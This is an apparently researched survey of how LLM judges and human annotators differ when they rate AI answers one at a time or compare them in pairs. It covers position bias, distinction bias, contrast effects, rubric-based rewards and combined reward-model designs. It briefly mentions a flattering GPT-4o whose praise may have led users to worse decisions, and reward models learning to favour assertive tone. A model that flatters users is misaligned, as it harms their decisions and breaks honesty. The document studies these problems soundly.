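A judge can have no overall lean toward the first or second answer and still be inconsistent, if it favors the first in some pairs and the second in others. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured only the overall lean, calculated as how far the first answer's share of verdicts was from 50%. Among 21 judges, the lean ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Reasoning models and the most capable models leaned less than small, cheap ones.

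The order in which a judge sees two answers matters most when they are close in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that inconsistent judgments of such pairs do little damage to an overall ranking, because swapping two nearly equal items is a small error. In a simulation and on two collections of human-rated texts, a judge's position bias was only weakly related to its ranking accuracy.

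Order effects are less dangerous to a reward model than distractors. If developers randomize the order of the answers, the reward model cannot learn to favor a position, because position is not a property of the answer itself. Order effects then only add noise to the labels. Suppose the better answer would win 90% of the time without any order effect, but position alone decides 30% of the verdicts. The better answer then wins 78% of the time, and the reward gap that a Bradley–Terry model learns shrinks from 2.2 to 1.3. A distractor such as an assertive tone is part of the answer, so a reward model can learn to reward it.

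Randomizing the order of the answers does not remove every effect of context. When Tripathi and colleagues asked two Llama 3 models to rank three answers, replacing one answer reversed the ranking of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

### Whether stronger judges narrow the gap

The most direct measure of the divergence is how often a judge's separate scores conflict with its own comparisons. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports this rate for 10,800 pairs of answers, using scores from 1 to 5.

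| Judge | Conflicts, whole-number scores | Conflicts, finer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

A tie in only one of the formats counts as a conflict, so the figures overstate how often the formats gave opposite winners. Finer scores, which use a 100-point scale and weight each possible score by its probability, removed between a fifth and a third of the conflicts, so those conflicts must have come from rounding.

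Larger Llama models had fewer conflicts, but GPT-4o had more than the 70B Llama, and Google's 9B Gemma model had fewer than the 27B version. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 had conflicts on 59% of pairs, twice as many as the ordinary version.

How often a judge's scores conflict with its comparisons may depend more on the answers than on the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores and comparisons conflicted on 24% of the *TrustJudge* pairs, but on 58% of the pairs in Bansal and colleagues' study. The answers in that study came from a single small model and were often much alike, while the *TrustJudge* answers came from many models and covered the whole range of scores evenly.

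More capable judges seem to handle distractors better in Jeong and colleagues' results, where the gap on adversarial pairs was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2 for GPT-4o. Capability made no consistent difference in Tripathi and colleagues' results. In comparisons, the 70B Llama was more easily distracted than the 3B one, but the larger Qwen was less easily distracted than the smaller one. The strongest judge in either study is GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how the best current models would do.

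Newer models have been tested more on separate scoring, with mixed results. In a smaller test by Landesberg, five judges scored answers separately to find the best of four. GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible improvement, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 48%, and Llama 3.3 70B achieved 19%. But GPT-5 achieved 21% in the main experiment, less than the 44% that GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, achieved in the smaller test.

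Separate ratings are still strongly compressed. Marks and Vollberg had nine chat models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, rate gains and losses one at a time, and none had an exponent above 0.37. They did not ask those three models to rate the sums together, so it isn't known whether comparison would reduce the compression as much as it did for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano.

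## Which kind of judgment better reflects the values to be learned

When joint and separate judgments conflict, which one to trust depends on why a quality matters. Judges who see both options have more information, but the user usually sees only one. Separate judgments are therefore a better guide to how an answer will feel to its user. For consequences that the user can't see, joint judgments are usually better.

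### The case for comparing

*On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, favors joint evaluation because it adds information without removing any.

Comparing options also helps people avoid ones that are simply worse. In Hsee's ice cream study, the smaller serving drew higher offers than the larger one only when each person saw just one of them. Hsee and colleagues point out that anyone choosing between two options is evaluating them jointly. Joint judgments therefore seem the natural standard for a reward model, which developers use to choose between responses on people's behalf.

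But one AI response is rarely better than another in every way. Usually one is more thorough and the other is clearer, and a judge who can see that the first covers more may still not know how much the extra coverage matters. Marginal Revolution raises the same doubt about the dictionaries. A book with 20,000 entries is heavier and slower to search than one with 10,000, so it might be worse most of the time. Students who paid more for it after seeing both may have been paying for entries they would never look up.

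### Distinction bias

*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) develops this worry into a theory. People usually choose by comparing options, then live with their choice in something close to separate evaluation. Distinction bias is the tendency, when comparing options, to give too much weight to differences that will hardly matter when one option is experienced alone.

The theory predicts which differences people will overrate. Someone who sees a single value can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or bad. Winning $1,000 and losing $1,000 therefore feel very different even when each is seen alone. Hsee and Zhang call this a qualitative difference. Winning $2,000 and winning $4,000 are both good, so the difference is quantitative and stands out only when people compare the two. A person choosing between a tedious job at $70,000 and an interesting one at $60,000 is likely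 to overestimate how much happier the extra money will make her, but not how much the tedium will bother her.

In their first experiment, 249 American students imagined selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group compared four sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). Four other groups each considered only one figure.

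| Copies sold | Happiness, joint evaluation | Happiness, separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Selling 240 copies instead of 80 added 5.2 points in joint evaluation but only 0.7 in separate evaluation, which could be due to chance. Selling 80 copies instead of none made a bigger difference in separate evaluation. When the researchers replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book, which students know how to judge, the joint and separate answers were almost identical.

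Students who rated four scenarios on one scale may have spread out their answers to show the order. A score of 3.34 for selling 80 copies might mean "third best of these four" rather than "I would be unhappy". The table alone therefore doesn't prove that comparing leads people to mispredict their feelings.

A second experiment measured real feelings. Students who compared several tasks predicted that reading 25 pleasant words, such as "love", would leave them happier than reading 10 (6.73 against 6.03). Students who actually read one of the lists were no happier after 25 words than after 10 (6.27 against 6.69). Others predicted how they would feel about one list without knowing about the other tasks, and their predictions resembled the readers' real feelings. The error therefore seems to come from comparing the lists.

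Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated both experiments with 824 people. They replicated the poem result but not the word result. Their participants copied and pasted the words, which may feel different from reading them. Still, the word result was the one that involved real experiences.

### Choosing a chocolate for someone else

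The experiment most relevant to AI feedback involved 243 students in China. The two options were to write about a failure in one's life while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. Some students chose for themselves. Others chose for fellow students, and were told to make them as happy as possible and that those students would never know about the other option. Two more groups received one of the options without a choice.

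In both groups of choosers, 65% picked the failure and the larger chocolate. Students who were assigned that option rated their experience at −0.71 on average, on a scale from −4 to 4, while those assigned the success and the smaller chocolate averaged 2.41. People choosing for others had predicted that the larger chocolate would be 2.2 points more enjoyable than the smaller one, but it was no more enjoyable.

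An annotator who compares two chatbot answers is much like the students who chose for others, and the user is like the students they chose for. The choosers meant well and knew that the other students would see only one option, but most still chose badly for them.

Overrating the chocolate may not fully explain the choice. After choosing, students predicted how they would feel about each task and each chocolate. Among those who chose for themselves, the average ratings for task and chocolate add up to 3.19 for the success with the smaller chocolate and 1.35 for the failure with the larger one, so their predictions favored the option most of them had rejected. The sum is crude because it weights the task and the chocolate equally, but it suggests that size influenced the choice more than it influenced the predictions.

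People sometimes choose against their own predictions. In another study by Hsee and colleagues, most participants chose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small one shaped like a heart, although most expected to enjoy the heart more. But when Hsee and Zhang asked 33 more students which option would make others happier, 66% named the failure with the larger chocolate, so most people seemed to expect that option to be better overall.

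The researchers report the same pattern with different materials. People who compared two episodes preferred a quieter noise with a picture of an ugly adult to a louder noise with a picture of a cute baby, but among people who experienced only one episode, those who got the louder noise and the baby were happier. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only the study by Anvari and colleagues, which did not cover the chocolates. Distinction bias in real choices is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from the people who proposed it.

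### The loudspeakers and how to choose them

Hsee and Zhang also describe a man shopping for expensive loudspeakers. One pair looked good with his furniture and the other looked ugly. A salesperson encouraged him to compare their sound in a soundproof room, where the ugly pair sounded slightly but distinctly better, so he bought it. At home he had no other pair to make the sound seem special, but he could see the speakers every day. Their look annoyed him so much that he soon moved them to the basement.

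Even with both pairs of speakers side by side, the salesperson could have asked the customer to concentrate on one pair, write down his impression, and then do the same with the other. Hsee and Zhang think it would be better still to put the pairs in different rooms and have him drink a cup of tea between the two visits. A test that is closer to life at home should better predict how happy he will be with the speakers there.

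Their advice to judge options separately applies only when the goal is a good experience and people will have that experience without the alternatives present. Someone buying a dress for a party should compare dresses, because the other guests will. A college admissions officer looking for the most able students should also compare applicants, because the goal is to find ability, not to enjoy reading an application.

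### When the alternative distorts the judgment

Distinction bias makes a real difference seem to matter more than it does, but a comparison can also make someone misjudge the option itself. Psychologists call it a contrast effect when one thing changes how someone judges another next to it. In *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, Jian (2025) argues that contrast effects can make comparative evaluation a worse basis for choice. For example, a buyer who wants a status symbol may consider a Jaguar expensive enough when comparing it with a very cheap Kia, but not when considering it alone.

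Jian's main example is Chad, who has to choose between his marriage and a new relationship. He cherishes the marriage when he considers it on its own, but the new relationship seems charmingly quirky by comparison, so he leaves the marriage. Once the marriage is over, the quirkiness loses its charm. Four conditions define such cases, where A is the new relationship and B is the marriage.

1. The agent chooses once between A and B, is certain to get the chosen one, and cannot have the other later.
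2. Considered alone, A seems unappealing and B seems appealing.
3. Considered together, A seems better, because B makes A's own features look more attractive.
4. The agent doesn't know that these evaluations differ, or how either outcome will seem after the choice.

Jian objects to choosing A under these conditions because the comparison rests on a distorted view of A, and choosing A removes the competing option that made it attractive. Separate judgments can also be wrong, but not because of a competing option that is about to disappear.

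This challenges standard theories of rational choice, which start from a person's preferences between pairs of options. A defender could require those preferences to be more than consistent, since Chad's can be consistent too. If he could also leave both partners, and always liked that option least, he would have a complete ranking with no cycles. Requiring undistorted judgments would rule out his choice, but many philosophers think that a rational choice has to make sense from the agent's own point of view, and staying would not have made sense to Chad.

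The defender could instead accept that Chad chose rationally, given how things seemed to him. Chad can even keep his new relationship attractive by comparing it with his old marriage. Jian replies that a choice can be rational and still rest on a worse basis than another that was available at the time. Chad may also come to wish he could undo the choice, and that wish is itself a comparative judgment. Comparing the new relationship with his lost marriage also fits badly with the common view that rational people evaluate their situation without regard to what they have given up.

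Jian concludes only that neither defense shows comparison to be better, not that people should always choose by separate evaluation. The first defense is easier for a developer to accept. The developer wants answers that are good for users and doesn't need to defend the annotators' rationality, so it in principle loses nothing by correcting a distorted judgment. But consistent labels would not show that the judgments were sound, because annotators can share a contrast effect like any other bias.

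The harder task is to tell whether a comparison distorts a judgment or informs it. Jian accepts that seeing an alternative can also help people understand an option better. For example, a 400-word answer about a tax rule may look thin next to one that lists two more exceptions. The judge has learned something useful if those exceptions apply to the user, but not if they are padding.

Hsee's CD changer study suggests a way to check whether an alternative gives people information in joint judgments. In that study, adding one sentence about the range of distortion brought separate judgments into line with joint ones. If information has this effect without an alternative, the alternative was probably supplying information too. This check is only partial, because a narrow range can exaggerate a small difference, just as an alternative can.

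### Neither mode is reliable

In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2018) rejects the idea that joint evaluation must be better because it provides more information. Separate evaluation can hide something important, but joint evaluation can give too much weight to something unimportant just because it is easy to compare. With the CD changers, most people don't know whether they would hear the difference in distortion, as Conversable Economist points out in a blog post of the same title about the article.

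Sunstein adds that sellers can exploit both kinds of judgment. When buyers see one product, the seller should display a strength they can judge, such as an intact cover, and state any weakness in terms that mean nothing to them. When buyers see two, the seller should invite an easy comparison on something that sounds important, whether or not it is. Marginal Revolution gives the hypothetical example of a computer maker that advertises a screen with 1.073 billion colors against a rival's 16.7 million and draws less attention to a battery that lasts 6 hours instead of 8.

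Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect even when nobody intends to deceive. Training on separate ratings could favor answers that are pleasant, tidy and full of claims nobody can check. Training on comparisons could favor answers with one more example than the alternative or, as the experiments with distractors suggest, a more assertive tone. Switching from one kind of judgment to the other may therefore replace one weakness with another.

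Sunstein concludes that the right mode depends on the goal, such as making consumers better off, preventing discrimination or deterring wrongdoing. He thinks "global evaluation" would be much better than either mode under the right circumstances, but is often not feasible. This presumably means considering the full range of options and everything important about them. He takes the same position in *Deciding Inconsistently* (2023), a chapter of a later book. His conclusion is sensible, but developers would still have to decide how to apply it, since one chatbot answer may have to serve several goals at once.

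### What each quality is for

Tone matters largely because of how it feels to read. A user can tell that a reply is rude or cold without seeing another reply, so separate ratings are good evidence of how users value tone. Comparisons may exaggerate small differences between two friendly replies, and a chatbot that is rewarded for every slight gain in warmth could end up gushing.

But a pleasant tone can also do harm. Users of the flattering GPT-4o may have enjoyed its praise and still made worse decisions because of it. A separate rating is evidence of how the praise felt, not of its effects. Regular users also remember earlier replies, so they don't experience each new one in complete isolation. Someone who has read a hundred compliments from a chatbot may find the next one tiresome, even if an annotator who hasn't seen the others finds it charming.

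Factual accuracy matters mostly because of its consequences. The wrong dose of a medicine is dangerous even if the patient never notices the mistake, so the argument from the user's experience does not apply here. Joint evaluation is the better guide to accuracy because a second answer can expose an error by contradicting it, but checking a source is better evidence than either kind of unaided judgment.

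Separate judgments of fairness can reflect comparisons that will remain part of people's lives. A new employee who earns less than her colleagues will keep seeing them at work, but she won't keep seeing the job offer she turned down. Similarly, if someone asks a chatbot how to split an inheritance, annotators who see only one proposal may notice how the siblings will feel about unequal shares. Annotators who compare two proposals may pay more attention to which one gives the user more.

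Noticing unfair treatment by the chatbot itself can require comparing its answers to different people. Suppose it gives a man more ambitious career advice than a woman with the same qualifications. Each may find the advice helpful, and neither sees the other's. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman found that joint evaluation reduced the influence of gender stereotypes in hiring, which also supports comparison here. Ordinary preference data would still not reveal the problem, because annotators usually compare two answers to the same person's question, not the answers that two people received.

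The scale of a harm also lies outside the user's experience. Suppose a town official asks a chatbot for a flood defense plan, and one answer would protect 500 homes while another would protect 5,000 at the same cost. The official may be equally pleased with either plan, much as people offered similar sums to save 2,000 or 200,000 birds. But 4,500 families could lose their homes under the first plan. A difference can have no effect on the user's happiness and still matter enormously to other people, so giving it weight is not distinction bias.

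Joint evaluation is clearly better at showing annotators that a plan protecting 5,000 homes does more than one protecting 500, but they still have to judge how much the difference matters, and they may get this wrong. They might treat the larger plan as only slightly better, or be as impressed by an increase from 500 homes to 510 as by an increase from 500 to 5,000.

### Whether there is a value to recover

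All these arguments depend on people having values for their judgments to reflect. Psychologists have long questioned whether they do. In 1995 Paul Slovic argued that people often don't have a complete set of preferences in advance, and construct them when asked. John Zaller had proposed something similar for politics in 1992. He argued that people hold a mixture of considerations about an issue, and their answer depends on which ones come to mind.

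On this view, a student works out a price for a dictionary from the considerations available, and seeing a second dictionary changes what those are. The price doesn't come from a fixed value that one kind of judgment reveals and the other distorts.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies these ideas to annotators and warns against treating all variation in their labels alike. Two annotators may give different labels because they weigh legitimate considerations differently. Sometimes an annotator has no underlying preference, which researchers call a non-attitude. Some labels also change with the wording of the question or the order of the answers, and a reward model should not learn these effects.

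The students who learned the range of distortion evidently had a preference that this information helped them apply, so joint–separate reversals are not just non-attitudes. Evaluation mode is also not quite like the order of the answers, because a second answer may contain a fact that the first one lacks. Some of the shift between modes is therefore worth learning, though some of it may be a contrast effect, which is not worth learning.

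Collecting more labels won't separate the two. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) points out that averaging removes random errors, but not errors that framing and context push in the same direction. In one of its experiments, targeted label swaps did far more damage than random noise at the same rate.

The paper is about choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice and go on to defend the option they rejected. Earlier experiments it cites show that asking for a preference can change it. When experimenters secretly switched people's choices between faces, the switch carried over into later choices, and when they secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, voting intentions shifted.

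Developers can also influence preferences deliberately. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers taught some people to judge short segments of play in a simple grid-world game by the reward collected, and others by how far the play fell short of the best possible. They also changed the wording of the question to match. When the reward model assumed the second standard, labels from people trained to use it produced near-optimal play more often than labels from a control group.

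The researchers could check the result because the game had a known goal. Some questions about AI answers can also be checked, such as whether a court case exists or how users felt after reading a reply. But there may be no fact about how much equality is worth compared with a larger total payoff. If annotators construct that trade-off on the spot, a developer who picks an evaluation mode helps determine it. Neither mode is then more accurate, so the developer needs a moral or practical reason for the choice.

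### Tests that need no true answer

Economists face a similar problem when they survey people about the value of clean water or a protected forest, because no market price exists to check the answers. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) proposes judging language models by the methods economists use for such surveys. Theoretical validity checks whether answers change with the things that should matter and stay the same when only irrelevant things change. Convergent validity checks whether different ways of asking give the same answer. Criterion validity compares what people say with something closer to the truth, such as what they actually pay.

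Six language models answered a published survey about water quality. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a policy that would improve the water but cost between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax for five years. Nine policies, ten tax levels, three household incomes and ten repetitions produced 2,700 votes per model. Because the models were acting as advisers, an inconsistent answer counts as a mistake rather than an unusual preference.

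The simplest test is whether support falls as the tax rises. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round trials, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that tax level. The newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, voted yes 0% and 8% of the time.

Other tests concerned scope, or how much improvement the household would get. A policy for a whole region should be worth at least as much as the same policy for only the local area. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the regional policy less than the local one in five of eight comparisons. The two newest models passed every comparison the researchers could score, even though each vote was on a single policy. Judges may therefore pass some scope tests without seeing the alternatives.

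But the test only rules out a lower value for the region than for the local area, and doesn't set how much higher it should be. The region was about 25 times larger, yet by one estimate Sonnet 5 valued a one-level improvement there at $1,463 a year, compared with $1,155 for the local area. That might be reasonable, since a household benefits most from clean water nearby.

The form of the question also mattered. When asked an open-ended question about the most a household should pay, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave median answers between $575 and $1,650, depending on the policy. Yet it had voted for every policy at a cost of $3,000 to a household with a lower income. Both questions concerned one policy at a time, so evaluation mode can't explain the conflict. The newest models did not take the open-ended version, but their estimated values averaged about four and six times those from the human survey.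 Alexander and Kling stress that passing their tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, not that they are correct.

Developers could test reward models in the same way. A plan that protects more homes at the same cost should not score lower, and making a wrong answer sound more confident should not raise its score. Judging by the earlier experiments, a model trained on separate judgments might be more likely to fail the first test, and a model trained on comparisons might be more likely to fail the second. Developers can find these failures without knowing the right score for a plan or an answer.

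Such tests still can't determine how much weight each quality deserves. In the earlier example, the ratings model scored responses by $5e + h$ and the comparison model by $5e + 4h$. Both models give higher scores for more clarity and for more depth, so both pass any test that checks only for that. A convergence test would show that they disagree, but not which is right. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the judgments, such as whether people who read the deeper tax advice made fewer mistakes on their returns.

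## Feedback designs that combine the two

Developers can combine separate judgments of single responses with joint judgments of pairs. Researchers have tried giving the separate judge a standard to measure against, having a judge study each response alone before comparing them, and fitting one reward model to both kinds of label. Most wanted more accurate reward models or better chatbots, and very few measured which qualities gained or lost weight.

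### A checklist for the separate judge

One sentence about the range of distortion removed the reversal in the CD changer study. A rubric could do the same for judgments of AI responses. Most judges can't tell from one answer whether an explanation of a tax rule is thorough, but they can easily check whether it mentions two particular exceptions. A rubric can also expose omissions that a reader with only one response would otherwise probably miss.

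With yes-or-no criteria, the reward is

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $z_j(y)$ is 1 if response $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. If clear wording has a weight of 5 and each exception a weight of 2, a clear answer that mentions one exception scores 7/9, or 0.78. Because the rubric fixes the weights, the judge's evaluation mode can no longer change how much depth counts. Whoever writes the rubric makes that decision instead, perhaps after looking at one response, several or none.

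*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a comparison can be derived from two responses' rubric scores but doesn't show which criteria each response met.

### Criteria drawn from a contrast

Rubric writers overlook things too. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that only rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers both get full marks, although one usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds a detail about acidic conditions that nobody asked for.

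Their method looks for such differences during training. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turns the differences into new criteria, removes duplicates and adds about eight criteria to a human-written rubric. Another language model then grades each answer separately, using the expanded rubric.

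As a control, o3-mini also wrote extra criteria after seeing only one answer. The table shows how a small Qwen model performed after training on each kind of reward.

| Reward used in training | Score on human-written rubrics | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall rating, no rubric | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
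| Plus criteria from one answer | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria from two answers | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Criteria from two answers beat criteria from one by 6.9 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 1.0 after adjustment for length. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from longer answers or qualities that usually accompany length. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also use an AI judge that compares answers. When a grader scored each answer separately against human-written rubrics, the advantage was only 0.3 points. This resembles Bansal and colleagues' 2023 finding that a reward model did best when the test used the same format as its training data.

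Rezaei and colleagues also found that the new criteria concerned evidence, practicality, organization, causal reasoning and the handling of uncertainty more often than the human-written ones did. Several of these are hard to judge in one answer. But the researchers didn't report whether criteria written from a single answer covered the same topics, so the difference may not come from comparing two answers. o3-mini also set the weights of the new criteria while looking at two answers, and distinction bias could make a small difference between them seem important.

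A rubric gives a grader a standard to judge by, but not the facts the grader lacks. One study compared several AI graders' verdicts on individual criteria with people's verdicts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the graders averaged 0.81 on general questions and 0.77 on expert ones.

### Rules that fit the verdict

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, also derive rubrics from contrasts, but their final judge sees both responses. During training, a language model first describes the preferred and the rejected response separately, quoting evidence for each point. It then writes a short list of rules that explains the preference. The researchers keep the list only if a judge using it reaches the original verdict, and train a smaller model to write similar lists for new pairs.

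They tested this on three sets of pairs with known winners. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a generator trained without the separate descriptions, and 85.8% with the full method. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, the full method scored 81.1%, while five conventional reward models scored between 44.8% and 54.3%. This is indirect evidence about attribute weights, since a judge can do well on those pairs only by giving style less weight than content.

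In one example, the task was to write an executive summary of a company. Without a rubric, the judge preferred a long report that had headings and broke off mid-sentence. The generated rubric sensibly required a complete summary. It also banned unrequested headings and bullet points, even though the user had said nothing about formatting. The generator may have turned an incidental feature of the worse answer into a rule.

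Checking that a rubric reproduces the original verdict, as *OpenRubrics* (2025) also does, doesn't prevent this. If annotators preferred an answer because of a contrast effect, the check will keep a rubric that justifies their choice and may discard one that corrects it. *C2* (2026) adds a different safeguard by training the judge to label each rubric as helpful or misleading. If the judge labels a rubric misleading, the system compares the responses without a rubric.

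The instructions in *QUBRIC* (2026) come closer to providing what the CD changer buyers needed. Each criterion must include every detail required to apply it, so the grader doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge. The instructions also treat anything both responses contain as probably essential. A mistake both responses make could therefore become a requirement, and a consideration both leave out will probably stay out of the rubric.

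### Studying each answer before comparing

Jeong and colleagues found that AI judges often described an answer's faults correctly and then chose it anyway. In their remedy, PREPAIR, the judge writes an assessment of each answer in a separate prompt, then receives both answers and both assessments and picks a winner. This should make the judge less likely to favor an answer because it looks impressive, while still letting it compare the two.

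In a control, the judge wrote the same kind of assessments with both answers in view. The table shows percent agreement with people's verdicts on the adversarial and ordinary pairs from the main test.

| Judge | Adversarial, direct comparison | Adversarial, assessed together | Adversarial, assessed separately | Ordinary, direct comparison | Ordinary, assessed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
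| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1 | 37.6 | 54.2 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8 | 43.3 | 53.6 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Writing assessments with both answers in view barely helped, but writing them separately helped the weaker judges a great deal. In both versions, the judge ended by comparing the answers side by side and choosing one, so a change of evaluation scale can't explain the difference. Seeing the other answer while assessing the first apparently harmed the weaker judges' performance.

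GPT-4o gained only one pair out of 319. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 each lost about 3 points, which suggests that the separate assessments also suppressed some useful comparisons. All of these judges are old, and the newest judges may gain as little as GPT-4o did.

PREPAIR triples the number of calls to the judge for a single pair of answers. The proportional increase is much smaller when a developer ranks many answers, because the judge can reuse its assessment of each one. For 64 answers, PREPAIR adds only 64 assessments to the 2,016 comparisons, although the judge also has more text to read in each comparison.

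Rubrics and separate assessments seem to help in partly different ways. When GPT-3.5 Turbo first wrote its own criteria for the question, its accuracy on adversarial pairs rose from 36.1% to 53.9%, about the same gain as with PREPAIR. With both, it reached 58.3%.

### Ratings first, then comparisons

Wang and colleagues trained their *HelpSteer2-Preference* reward model on both formats. They first fitted it to helpfulness ratings with squared error, then trained it on comparisons, giving more weight to stronger preferences. The ratings give the model a sensible starting point, and the comparisons separate responses that got the same rating.

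The combined model scored 93.7 on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for ratings alone and 92.7 for the weighted comparisons alone. The second stage of training had moved its parameters away from those of the ratings-only model, and extending that change to about one and a half times its original size raised the score to 94.1. Training in this order didn't guarantee a gain, since the score was 92.7 when the second stage used the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

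The second stage also loses the main advantage of ratings. The ratings model's scores usually lie between 0 and 4, and each number has a meaning, such as "mostly helpful" for 3. The final model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a single score no longer shows whether a response is good enough.

Before training on the comparisons, the researchers excluded the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. Together with their other filters, this raised the annotators' agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Excluding these close pairs makes sense for training, but a study of evaluation mode would need them.

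The image reward model in *Think Before You Score* keeps a meaningful rating scale while learning from pairs. It writes a rubric for an image, checks each criterion and gives a score, with no other image in its input. In a later stage, it evaluates each image in a pair several times, still separately. An evaluation of the better image is rewarded if its score exceeds the other image's average score by a set margin.

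A wider gap between the two images' scores brings no extra reward. When the reward was based on the Bradley–Terry model, a wider gap always increased it, and the scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale. Apparently the reward model's own scores determined which image in each pair counted as better, so this stage may not have added any joint judgments.

### Choosing the format as evidence comes in

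A rating is often cheaper than a comparison, but comparisons are better at separating the best candidates. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, propose an algorithm that tracks each item's estimated value and the uncertainty of that estimate. After every label, it picks the rating or comparison that should do the most, per unit of cost, to reduce serious mistakes about which items belong in the final selection. Near the end of the budget, it instead picks the question most likely to improve the selection immediately.

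In one simulation, the algorithm had to find the best 2 of 40 items with a budget of 160 ratings, where each comparison counted as three ratings. It used the first half of the budget mostly for ratings, then gradually moved to comparisons between the leading candidates. Across 24 versions of the problem, using only ratings produced losses 1.3 to 15.9 times as large as the algorithm's. Using only comparisons did about as well as the algorithm when a comparison counted as two ratings, but produced larger losses when it counted as three.

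The model behind the algorithm assumes that people express the same values in both formats. If item $i$ has value $\theta_i$, then

$$P(\text{thumbs up for } i) = \Phi\big(\beta_0(\theta_i - \theta_0)\big), \qquad P(i \succ j) = \Phi\big(\beta_1(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid. $\theta_0$ is the value at which thumbs up and thumbs down are equally likely, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are the accuracies of ratings and comparisons. The accuracies can differ, but the same $\theta_i$ appears in both formulas.

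That assumption could cause mistakes if evaluation mode changes what people value. In the earlier example with invented numbers, judges rate the clear response S above the deep response J when they see one response at a time, but usually choose J when they see both. An algorithm that starts with ratings could drop J before anyone compares it with S.

Goldberger and Rudi defend the assumption by citing a 2020 study by Pérez-Ortiz and others, in which one value per item fitted both people's ratings and their comparisons well. They also tested what happens when the algorithm is given the wrong accuracies or when evaluators differ from one another, and in most cases the results were only modestly worse. They did not simulate evaluators whose values change with the format, and all of their results come from simulations.

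### Comparing throughout training

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, remove the usual mismatch between people who compare responses and a reward model that scores them one at a time. Before training with their method, Pairwise-RL, the system chooses a reference answer $y^*$ for each prompt, known as the anchor. Whenever the chatbot writes a new answer $y$, the reward model reads both and estimates the probability that the new one is better. It does this in both orders, and the average becomes the reward:

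$$r(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(y \text{ better} \mid y \text{ first}) + P(y \text{ better} \mid y^* \text{ first})\big].$$

An answer identical to the anchor gets exactly 0.5. The researchers trained the reward model on about 262,000 human comparisons. On an internal Chinese test, it picked the preferred answer in 69.5% of pairs, compared with 65.8% for a conventional reward model. On unfamiliar prompts, the figures were 74.4% and 70.9%. The two models were about equal on RewardBench.

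They then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with each method. Pairwise-RL raised the average score on internal tests from 50.9 to 52.3. Scores rose by 3.0 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and by 2.4 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but fell by 1.5 on a programming test.

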